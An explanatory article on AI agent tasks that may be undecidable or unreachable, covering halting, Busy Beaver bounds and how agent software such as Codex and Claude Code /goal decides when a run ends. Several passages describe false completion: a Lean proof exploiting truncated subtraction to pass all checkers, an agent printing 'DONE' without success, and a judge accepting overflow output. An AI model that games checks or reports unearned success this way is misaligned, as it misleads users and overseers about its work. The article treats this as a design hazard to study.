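# Assigning AI agents tasks that may be undecidable or unreachable

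## Which tasks have no guaranteed end

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until something ends the run. Most tasks that people give agents have a clear end, such as when the tests pass or the form is submitted. Other tasks end only if they succeed. If someone asks an agent to find an exception to a mathematical conjecture, or to prove a conjecture that nobody has proved, the request defines success exactly but gives the agent no way to tell that it will never succeed. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with what step-by-step procedures can compute, has studied such searches since the 1930s.

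A simple program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the 1742 claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It takes the even numbers in order, starting from 4. For each number n, it goes through the primes p up to n/2 and checks whether n − p is also prime. If it finds such a pair (for 10, the pair 3 and 7), it moves on to the next even number. If it finds none, it prints n and halts. The check for each n always finishes, because there are only so many primes to try, but the whole program halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Quanta Magazine's *How the Slowest Computer Programs Illuminate Math's Fundamental Limits* describes a 27-rule version that an anonymous programmer published in 2015 for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules.

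If the program halts and prints a number, the question is settled, because anyone can confirm with a finite check that no pair of primes adds up to that number. If the program is still running after a year, it has checked every even number up to some limit without finding an exception, but the next one could still be an exception. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi carried the check to 4 × 10¹⁸ in 2014, and the question remains open for larger numbers.

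Long searches that found no counterexample have misled people in this part of mathematics. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many primes lie below x. Up to 10¹⁹ the estimate never falls below the true count, so a search for an exception in that range would find nothing. Yet an exception exists near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* recounts from papers by Büthe and by Chao and Plymen. In principle there is a number of steps after which a 27-rule machine that has not halted never will, but Quanta Magazine points out that nobody could write that number down in the physical universe.

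Anyone who uses Goldbach's conjecture as an example of an open problem now has to check that it is still open, because AI systems settled several famous conjectures in 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a related but weaker result, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026): every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, which requires two primes, because it also allows numbers such as 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. Goldbach's conjecture itself is still open. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on 4 December, treats it as a conjecture, and a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics includes it among the big problems that mathematicians generally view as out of reach of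 current methods.

### What ends an agent's run

Unlike the Goldbach program, an agent usually has no halting rule of its own. The program that runs the model, called the agent software, feeds it results, starts new turns and applies a test, called the stop check, to decide whether the run is over. A turn is one cycle in which the model works and then hands control back. Each further turn costs money because providers bill model use in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word.

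For open math problems, the stop check is often a proof checker. The website Left to Solve, whose front page is titled *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents*, invites people to point their agents at a problem. The agents submit proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. In late November 2026 the site showed 75 agents at work and 368 accepted proofs, mostly of known results. No open problem had been solved there. A rejection applies only to the submitted proof, so it doesn't show whether the next attempt will pass or whether any attempt could.

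The instructions also tend to discourage stopping. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg describes a typical successful request, which names the problem, asks for a Lean certificate and adds "Don't give up" and "Keep trying". She reports that such requests have solved real problems, including some she had failed to solve herself, but that they fail on plenty of others. For those problems, the request as worded gives the agent no point at which to stop.

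A stop check can also end a run too early, because it tests only the condition somebody wrote down. Karazoupis demonstrated this with Goldbach. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to n with a requirement that a difference of this kind equal zero, and the pair 3 and 3 then passed for every even number from 6 upward. All six checking programs in the experiment accepted the proof. In a separate count over 999,998 even numbers, the pair gave the right sum for exactly one. An agent that submitted such a proof would pass the check without doing the task, which is a false completion.

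### Decidable, undecidable and merely out of reach

Five terms describe how a task can fail to end, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | What it describes | Meaning | An agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidable | A class of yes-or-no questions | One procedure always halts with the right answer | Does this folder contain two identical files? |
| Semi-decidable | A class of yes-or-no questions | A procedure halts on every yes but may run forever on a no | Does any input, of any length, make this program crash? |
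| Undecidable | A class of yes-or-no questions | No procedure always halts with the right answer | Will the program that a customer has just uploaded ever finish, whatever program it is? |
| Independent | A single statement | A given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it | Show from this lease alone whether the tenant may keep bees, when the lease never mentions animals |
| Unreachable | A task | It cannot succeed, for logical reasons or for lack of time, means or permission | Publish this update to a server whose password nobody has supplied |

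The crash question shows how a semi-decidable search works. The search interleaves its tests, running the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. If it tested the inputs one after another, the program might hang on the first input and the search would never reach the second. The interleaved search eventually finds a crash if any input causes one, and otherwise runs forever. This class of questions is therefore semi-decidable, but it is also undecidable.

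Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. This and other undecidability results rule out only a procedure that solves every instance, a limit that lecture notes from the University of Illinois call a "huge caveat". Existing tools can determine whether most of the programs people give them halt, and they return an inconclusive result for the rest.

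No single yes-or-no question is undecidable in Turing's sense, because some program always prints the correct answer and halts. For Goldbach's conjecture, that program is either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no", though nobody knows which. An agent working on a single conjecture instead faces the risk that the conjecture is independent of the axioms in use, or simply very hard to settle.

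### What finite evidence can settle

The person assigning a task can sort these cases more practically by asking what an agent could observe in a finite time that would end the work.

For some tasks, a single example is enough to confirm a yes. These include searching for a counterexample to a general claim by checking cases one by one, and searching for an input that crashes a program. When an AI system produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have inverses, it disproved the conjecture. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, was less impressed by the counterexample than he would have been by a proof, but it still ended the search.

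Some tasks can't be completed by checking cases, because a single case can show that the agent has failed but no number of cases can show that it has succeeded. Examples are making sure that a claim holds for all numbers, or that a payment system never charges a customer twice. Goldbach's conjecture shows how the wording of a task matters. An agent asked to find an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes could succeed by checking numbers one at a time, but an agent asked to confirm that no such number exists would need a proof.

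Observation cannot be relied on to prove or disprove some claims. The Collatz conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and multiplied by three and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) still listed the conjecture as open in October.

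The University of Illinois' *Undecideable problems would prove much of mathematics* writes the Goldbach and Collatz conjectures as short programs. The Goldbach program tries every pair for a given number. If all of them fail, the conjecture is false, and the program enters an endless loop that the programmer included on purpose. The Collatz program has no such line because there is no point at which it could detect every kind of failure. A starting number might fall into a repeating cycle that avoids 1, which could be detected. But it might instead grow without limit, and then every finite stretch of the sequence would look like the early part of a long sequence that eventually reaches 1. Finding numbers that do reach 1, however many, would not prove the conjecture either.

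Ordinary operations work also produces claims that no finite amount of observation can settle, such as "this server will recover infinitely often". The server could crash for good after a thousand recoveries, or recover after a month of downtime. An agent told to watch the server until it can determine whether the claim is true will never finish.

A proof can still settle any of these claims, so one way to look for an answer is to search for a proof and a disproof at the same time. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a checker can test any string in finite time. A program can therefore list all strings, shortest first, test whether each one proves the statement or its negation, and halt when it finds one that does. The program halts if the axioms settle the statement, but runs forever if the statement is independent of them.

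Some independent statements of this type concern quite small programs. Quanta Magazine describes a 748-rule machine, devised by Stefan O'Rear, that halts only if Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the axioms beneath almost all modern mathematics, contains a contradiction. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, those axioms cannot prove that the machine runs forever unless they are contradictory. If they prove nothing false about which machines halt, they cannot prove that it halts either, so the double search never ends.

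If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Checking that number disproves the conjecture, and the check can be carried out in any reasonable set of axioms. A search for both a proof and a disproof from those axioms could therefore run forever only if the conjecture is true and the axioms cannot prove it. Nobody has shown whether this is the case.

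Even where a proof exists, knowing that a blind search for it will halt is of little practical use, because there are too many strings to check. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 characters. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the model Claude in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Models can find such proofs because they do not search blindly. For the same reason, a model's failure to find a proof does not rule out every proof up to a given length, as a failed blind search would.

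### Four failures that look the same

Four agents are each told to continue until the checker accepts, and each has reached turn 400 with nothing accepted. The first is looking for a counterexample to a conjecture that is true, so none exists. The second is trying to prove a statement that is independent of its axioms, so no proof exists. The third is looking for a proof that exists but is far too long for it to write in the time available. The fourth needs a file that nobody uploaded or a permission it lacks, or has contradictory instructions, such as a request for two odd numbers with an odd sum.

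The four logs can look much alike, with each rejected attempt followed by a new idea that is also rejected. The blocked agent's log may contain an error message, but the rejections don't distinguish the other three agents from one another. A contradiction as plain as the one about odd numbers would be found quickly, but one in a long specification might not be.

An early failure can be weak evidence that a task is impossible, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Before the November proof, a team at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that the model quickly gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question. Someone reading the record of that attempt could reasonably have concluded that the hypothesis was false, independent, or true but impossible for any machine to prove. A later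 effort with a Claude model found a proof.

Each case calls for a different response. If a file is missing, the agent should message whoever has it, which might take a minute. A long proof needs more time or a better method. If no counterexample exists, the agent should switch to proving the claim, and if the statement is independent, no amount of work within the same axioms will help. A cutoff is a limit on turns, time, tokens or money, fixed in advance regardless of the task, so it applies to all four cases alike. It may end the long proof a day before completion, yet allow hundreds of useless turns when a file is missing. The agent still has to decide what to do when its lack of success so far does not show which case it is in.

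## What computability theory rules out and what it leaves open

A cutoff is safe if it never ends a run that would have succeeded. Anyone who could compute a safe cutoff for each task could run an agent until then and, if it had found nothing, conclude that it never would, even without knowing why. Turing's 1936 proof about halting also rules out any general method for computing such cutoffs.

Textbooks now give the proof in roughly this form. Suppose a program H takes any program P and any input x, always halts, and correctly outputs whether P halts on x. Someone could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of a program P as input. D runs H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts.

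D can take its own text as input. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts, and H is wrong again. We assumed that H is right about every program, so H cannot exist.

No program can compute, for every P and x, a cutoff t such that P either halts on x within t steps or never halts. If such a program existed, someone could build H by computing t, running P on x for t steps and checking whether it had halted. H cannot exist, so the program that computes t cannot exist either.

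Every cutoff rule that a computer can apply will therefore stop some program that would have halted later. This is true even of a rule that allows a trillion steps per line of code, or 10 to the power of the program's length. Any such rule fails on infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many exceptions, a programmer could put them in a table with their correct limits, and the corrected rule would never stop a program too early, which is impossible.

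Turing's argument applies to rules that must cover all programs. Any single program has a safe cutoff, which is the step at which it halts or, if it never halts, any number. Some restricted classes of programs also have computable limits. For example, an agent that compares every pair of files in a folder has a known number of comparisons to make.

### How long a small program can run

Safe cutoffs grow as fast as the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states takes before halting when started on a blank tape. Any such machine still running after BB(n) steps will run forever. BB(n) is therefore the smallest safe cutoff for n-state machines, but no program can compute it for every n.

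The busy beaver number is 6 for two-rule machines and 21 for three-rule machines, Quanta Magazine reports. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the collaboration checked it with Coq, a program that verifies every step. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-rule machine that halts after exactly this many steps. Confirming that it halts took only a simulation, but nobody could prove until 2024 that no other five-rule machine halts later.

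For six-rule machines, the longest known run that halts is too long to write in ordinary notation. In January 1990 the record was about 8.7 quadrillion steps. It is now more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, on a machine that the contributor mxdys found in June 2025. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In the record, a tower of about eight tens gives the height of a second tower, which gives the height of a third. Contributors analyze such machines without running every step, using simulators that prove rules for skipping huge numbers of steps at once.

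The exact value of BB(6) may never be found. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-rule machines were still unresolved, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. One is Antihydra, which contributors singled out in June 2024 because deciding whether it halts means solving a problem much like the Collatz conjecture. Contributors have run all the unresolved machines for at least 10 trillion steps, but a machine can run longer than that and still halt. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, records a six-rule machine that one contributor found to halt after 30,505,241,149,212 steps, about three times as many.

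For somewhat larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot establish any safe cutoff. The 748-rule machine, once the smallest of its kind, halts only if set theory contains a contradiction. bbchallenge's *Logical independence* records that in February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-rule machine that halts only if set theory with an extra axiom about very large infinite sets contains a contradiction. If this stronger set of axioms is consistent, the 493-rule machine runs forever, but neither the stronger axioms nor those of ordinary set theory can prove that it does.

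The standard axioms cannot prove that any particular number N, however large, is a safe cutoff for all 493-rule machines. If they could, they could also prove that House's machine never halts, because a finite but enormous calculation would show that it has not halted after N steps. But the axioms cannot prove that it never halts. House also built a 372-rule machine with the same property for Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that 20 rules are enough for set theory and 10 for Peano arithmetic.

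A proof can nevertheless settle whether a machine halts without anyone knowing the Busy Beaver number for its size. In 2016 Aaronson, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear described a 744-rule machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, found a Lean proof of the hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine described in *Transformation*. The proof also shows that this machine runs forever, although mathematicians still don't know BB(744).

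### Families of questions and single questions

In Turing's sense, only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, so the term does not apply to a single famous conjecture, though people often use it that way.

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that would determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Poonen's *Undecidability in Number Theory* starts with individual equations. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 29 has the solution (3, 1, 1). With 30 on the right-hand side, no solution was known until 1999, and the smallest involves ten-digit numbers. Poonen listed 33 as unsolved, and in 2019 Andrew Booker found a solution with sixteen-digit numbers. Someone who had searched all the ten-digit numbers without finding a solution for 33 would have been wrong to conclude that none existed.

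However, Hilbert's general method does not exist. Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. For any program, one can write an equation that has a whole-number solution if and only if the program halts, so a method for all equations would also decide halting.

The same question for solutions in fractions stayed open until October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no general method exists for those either. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that mathematicians had been stuck because nobody could write an equation that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions. OpenAI's 62-page proof gets around this obstacle with help from two companion papers.

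In November, Elliot Glazer released an AI-generated proof that such an equation exists, and Ashay Burungale released a more accessible, AI-assisted one. The equation makes it possible to take any equation in whole numbers and add a condition that forces each unknown to be whole, so a method for fractions would also answer the original question. Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, judge that Burungale's proof can safely be taken as complete, which settles the problem in a stronger form and without OpenAI's argument. Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, showed that 38 unknowns are enough to make the fraction version undecidable, compared with Sun's figure of nine for whole numbers.

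An agent looking for a rational solution to one particular equation may still find one or prove that none exists, even though it has no procedure that would work on every equation.

### When independence would imply truth

A single conjecture may be independent of the standard axioms, but for many conjectures, knowing this would reveal the answer. The reasoning about a false Goldbach conjecture applies to any claim of the form "no number has property P", where a computer can check in finite time whether a given number has P. The standard axioms can refute every false claim of this kind, so any such claim they cannot refute is true.

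If an agent has failed to prove Goldbach's conjecture, proving that the conjecture is independent of the axioms would be no easier. A proof of independence has to show that the axioms cannot refute the conjecture, and by the argument above, this implies that the conjecture is true. The agent would therefore have proved Goldbach's conjecture, though from slightly stronger assumptions, such as the consistency of the axioms.

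The argument doesn't apply to the Collatz conjecture, which could be both independent and false, because a starting number whose sequence grows forever would be a counterexample that no finite check could confirm. The argument also fails for the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms neither refute nor prove it, and mathematicians still disagree about whether it has a truth value.

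### Answers that remain available

Turing's result leaves a good deal of room for someone willing to ask for less than a final answer in every case.

Adding a limit to an undecidable question can make it decidable. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is decidable for every n, because there are only finitely many strings to check, so the task always ends. The checking time grows exponentially with n, and a "no" rules out only proofs up to that length.

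One can also keep the question and drop the requirement that the answer be final. In 1965, E. Mark Gold, in *Limiting Recursion*, and Hilary Putnam, in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times, as long as they eventually settle on the right one. Such a procedure can solve the halting problem. It starts by outputting "runs forever", simulates the program, and switches to "halts" if the program halts. It changes its answer at most once and ends up right about every program.

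An agent could work in the same way, reporting "no counterexample up to 10¹²" and updating the report as it goes. The user could act on the latest report at any time, but would never get a signal that the report is final. The procedure also doesn't help the user decide how long to keep paying for updates.

Some questions cannot be settled even by a procedure that may revise its answers. One is whether a server will recover infinitely often. If an adversary controls the server while a watcher keeps a current answer, the adversary can make the server crash and recover repeatedly while the answer is "no", and keep it down while the answer is "yes". The watcher then either settles on the wrong answer or never settles. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, derive a purely mathematical example from the existence of the equation that picks out the whole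 numbers. They show that no procedure, even one of this kind, can determine for every system of polynomial equations whether its fractional solutions are spread through the whole solution set or all satisfy some further equation.

Another concession is to accept a small chance of error, as Cristian Calude and Michael Stay do in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008). Their argument starts from the fact that an N-bit program that halts at step t also describes t, since running the program and counting its steps gives t. Most numbers far above 2ᴺ need many more than N bits to describe, so a short program can halt very late only at one of the rare numbers with a short description. Calude and Stay then assume a probability distribution over running times that is computable and fixed in advance. For any chosen error level, such as one in a million, they show how to compute a time T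 after which a program still running has less than that chance of ever halting.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about running times. There are at most 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so if the bound held for the actual share of programs that halt after T, one could require a share smaller than 1 in 2ᴺ. No program of that length could then halt after T, and T would be a safe cutoff, which Turing's argument rules out. People also don't give agents programs drawn at random. They choose a conjecture because it is interesting, and usually because easy searches have already failed. The theorem gives some support to the intuition that a program that has run for an extremely long time without halting will probably never halt, but it gives no usable number for the Goldbach program.

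### Language models as judges of termination

If most programs people write are easier to analyze than the worst case, a model might often be able to tell whether a program will halt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested this on 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for software verification tools. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input, and the rest can run forever on some input. Five language models classified each program as "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness, a graph that traces an endless path through the program. A separate verification tool, UAutomizer, checked the witness.

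The competition's scoring discourages overconfidence. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if the witness is valid, and a wrong one loses 16. "Unknown" scores zero. In both cases, answering scores better on average than "unknown" only if the chance of being right is above 16 in 17, or about 94%. For non-termination, this assumes that the witness is valid.

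Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. Under this rule OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The weaker models gained most from abstaining. Qwen3-32B went from 225 points with single answers to 2,895, and GPT-4o went from −5,145 to 546.

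The models were much worse at proving that a program can run forever than at recognising it. Of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers, only 41.4% came with a witness that UAutomizer accepted. Most of the rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs but described an endless path that the tool could not confirm. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in multithreaded programs. The gap matters to someone deciding whether to stop a run, because a valid witness proves that waiting is pointless, but without one they have to weigh the prediction against the model's error rate.

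These results don't conflict with Turing's proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. The benchmark has 2,328 programs, and a lookup table could score perfectly on any finite set. It also contains only programs whose correct answer somebody already knew, and Sultan and colleagues point out that contributors did not design it to be adversarial. The models were also allowed to abstain and to make mistakes.

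*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) proves that any model that always answers yes or no to halting questions is wrong about infinitely many of them. The proof uses the same table as the argument about cutoff rules. If there were only finitely many errors, the table could correct them all and give a perfect procedure, which Turing proved impossible. But infinitely many errors can still be rare, and the theorem doesn't show how often they occur among programs that anyone would write.

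### Accuracy, trust and "don't know"

A model that may abstain can avoid all errors, if only by always abstaining. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an accurate and trusted system cannot reason at human level. A system is accurate in this sense if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

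The proof resembles Turing's. Let A be the system, and assume for simplicity that it always produces an output. We can write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G halts. If A outputs "halts", G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts at once. If A is accurate, it can't output "halts", because G would then loop forever. So G halts, which means "runs forever" would also be false, and A can only output "don't know". Yet anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G halts.

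This result depends largely on the definitions. The human "proof" that G halts assumes that A is accurate, and trusting A means making that assumption, on whatever grounds. If the trust is misplaced, A may output "halts", and G will then loop while the people who trusted A believe they have proved that it halts. A cannot safely make the same assumption, because if it reasoned from its own accuracy to the output "halts", that output would make G loop.

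This handicap comes from the way G is built around A, and the same construction works on people. A program could wait for Alice to type whether it will halt and then do the opposite. Alice can never truthfully type "halts", but a bystander who is sure that she will reply, and that she never types anything false, can work out that the program will halt. A second AI system could be the bystander for A just as well as a human could. The theorem therefore distinguishes whoever the program consults from everyone else, not necessarily machines from people. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

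"Human level" is also a demanding standard, because a system fails it with a single miss, even on a program written to make it fail. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system that falls short of this standard could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining A to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because one can build a new G around the retrained system.

Two extensions are closer to the conditions agents work in. The first asks whether a program halts within T steps, which is decidable. For every T there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. But A must output "don't know" on this program unless it runs for nearly T steps. Adding a limit therefore makes a question answerable, but answering it may still take a lot of computation. The second extension covers systems that give probabilities. If such a system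 always halts and its stated probabilities are never off by more than 0.25, it must abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

Agent software can put a model in A's position without anyone intending it. If the software asks the model to predict whether its run will still be going in an hour, and ends the run whenever the model says yes, then every yes will be false, however good the model's judgement. An accurate model could only say no or abstain, even about a run that was plainly stuck. The designer can avoid this by asking a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the software does with the prediction, such as whether the run would still be going in an hour if nothing stopped it.

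## How agent software decides that a run is over

No program can compute a safe cutoff for every task, so agent software relies on a stop check that will sometimes be wrong. Current designs differ in who or what performs the check, what information is available to it, which verdicts it can return and what happens when it returns none. To compare them, suppose a user asks an agent to find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and there is none it can find. The agent writes a search program, runs it, finds nothing and returns control to the software, which then has to decide whether to start another turn.

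### When the model stops calling tools

The simplest design has no separate judge of whether a run is over. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, calls the model and checks its output. If the output contains a tool call, for example to run a program, the library runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. If the output is text with no tool calls, the library returns it as the final output and the run ends, as OpenAI's *Running agents* explains.

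In the Goldbach search, the first model call produces the program and a request to run it. The second call gives the model the result that every even number up to a billion passed. The run continues if the model requests a longer search and ends normally if it writes "no counterexample up to 10⁹". The library checks only the form of the output, so it does not distinguish this ending from one in which the model found a counterexample.

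A model that keeps calling tools eventually reaches a turn limit. OpenAI's *Runner* counts a model call and any tool calls it leads to as one turn, whereas a turn in a coding agent can include dozens of model calls. Tessl, a registry of software documentation, lists a default limit of 10 turns for version 0.6.0, from November 2025. Under that default, a Goldbach search that needs more than ten model calls ends with an error.

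LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, limits a run to 25 "super-steps" by default in its JavaScript version. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the same default for the company's core Python library. A super-step is one tick of the scheduler. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer on LangChain's forum, nirgi, was confused that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. The reply was that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many tools run in parallel. By that count, the default of 25 allows a simple agent about 12 model calls.

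### Feeding the same prompt back

A dozen model calls are too few for a long search, and models often stop to report while work remains. The Ralph loop avoids both problems by restarting the agent whenever it stops. In the version for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin intercepts the end of the session and resubmits the original prompt. The files stay in place, so the agent can read its earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the loop continues until Claude outputs a set phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches the iteration limit given in the command.

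The first iteration of the Goldbach search leaves a program and a log that shows no exception up to a billion. The second starts from the same request, finds the log and extends the range. An honest agent never has a reason to print "DONE", so the run ends after the tenth iteration if the limit is 10, or when the user cancels it if there is no limit.

If the agent prints "DONE" in the third iteration without having found a counterexample, the loop ends there, because the plugin looks for the phrase and does not examine the log. Only the working model judges whether the task is complete, and it has no separate way to report failure. A user who wants to let the agent give up therefore has to let the same phrase mean either success or failure.

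### Goals with a stored status

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI added its own version of the Ralph loop to Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, as Willison reported in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026). The user types /goal and an objective. The software stores the objective in a database with a status, running totals of tokens and time, and a token budget if the user has set one. Because the status is separate from the conversation, the software can mark a run as ended without marking it as successful.

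The first version of Codex /goal had four statuses: active, paused, budget-limited and complete. The model could set only "complete", according to *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku, 2026). Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* describes a later version that adds "blocked" and "usage-limited". In that version, the model can report that a goal is complete or blocked, the user can pause, resume or clear it, and the software enforces the limits.

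Before it starts another turn, the software checks that the conversation is idle, the user has not queued a message, the goal is still active, no limit has been reached and the agent is not in a planning-only mode. Shi writes that the software "should not keep paying for self-talk", so it also does not start another turn if the model only wrote text and called no tools in the previous automatic turn.

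Codex stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition" (OpenAI, *Follow a goal*), and no second model reviews the result. To make that confidence harder to reach, the prompt that starts each new turn instructs the model to turn the objective into concrete deliverables and match each one to evidence. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, adds that passing tests are not enough if the objective requires more than the tests cover.

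After the first turn of the Goldbach search, this audit checks for one deliverable, an even number with evidence that no two primes add up to it. The turn produced none, so the model cannot justify "complete". It cannot justify "blocked" either, because it can always search further. The goal stays active and the software starts a second turn, which ends the same way.

If each turn uses 10,000 tokens and the user has set a budget of 200,000, the budget runs out in turn 20. The software then changes the status to budget-limited and prompts the model to start no new work and to summarise what it tried, what it found and the best next step. The user gets an accurate record of the unsuccessful search. Without a budget, the search continues until the account reaches its usage limit, the user steps in or the model takes a turn without calling a tool.

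Instructions for Codex goals by udecode, the group behind the Plate text editor, let an agent mark a goal "blocked" only after it has been blocked repeatedly and can no longer make useful progress. Difficulty and an exhausted budget do not count. A missing password would therefore qualify after several attempts, but an unsuccessful search would not.

The user can also define in advance when the agent should give up. XAI Router's *Codex Goals Guide* summarises OpenAI's advice as six things that a strong goal defines, including how to stop when "no defensible path remains". In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex should stop improving a set of prompts when further changes would need product or policy guidance. For the Goldbach search, a user could write "stop and report if your only remaining idea is to check larger numbers". The model could apply this rule after the first few turns, without judging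 whether the conjecture is true.

Open-ended searches can go well under this design when there is something to find. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company used Codex to look for bugs in heavily audited software, including Rust, curl and zlib. Every Rust bug it submitted came from a /goal run. A bug search has the same form as a counterexample search. Trail of Bits stresses choosing the right number of outcomes per run. Asking for a set number of bugs lets the run end, provided the software contains that many and the agent can find them.

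### A second model as judge

Claude Code also has a /goal command, which hands the decision to a different model. After each turn, the software sends the user's condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. Anthropic's documentation lists three verdicts:

- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn and takes the judge's reason as guidance.
- **Met:** the software clears the goal and records it as achieved.
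- **Impossible:** the judge has concluded that the condition can never be satisfied, so the software clears the goal and records it as failed.

The judge can read only the conversation and cannot run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without an error.

After the first turn of the Goldbach search, the judge reads that the program found no exception up to a billion, so the only verdict it can justify is "not yet met." Claude searches further, and after the second turn the judge reads the same report with a larger number. By turn 40 the log is longer, but the judge still has no better grounds for any other verdict.

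The judge can also wrongly accept a run as successful. Earlier searches have covered the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so a well-informed agent would start there. But many programs store whole numbers in a 64-bit format that goes up to only about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Beyond that, the arithmetic can wrap around to negative numbers, and a program that doesn't check for this might falsely report an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The judge would see the output that the condition required and could not rerun the check with larger integers, so it might well return "met".

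Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can guard against this with a shell command that must succeed before the goal counts as done. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* calls such a command a quality gate. For the Goldbach search, the gate could be a script that looks for two primes that add up to the proposed number, using arithmetic that handles integers of any size. It would normally find a pair within moments and reject the number. The software runs the gates first and skips the judge if one fails.

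The gate also fails on every turn when the agent has no number to propose. By default, the software allows three retries and then pauses the goal. That default makes sense when the agent can't fix a failing test suite, but here it would pause the search after a few turns, even if the search was going well.

### When no verdict comes

Claude Code does not call the judge while a background command is running. An agent is likely to run a long search in the background, so if Claude starts a Goldbach program with no upper limit, the judge may never return a verdict.

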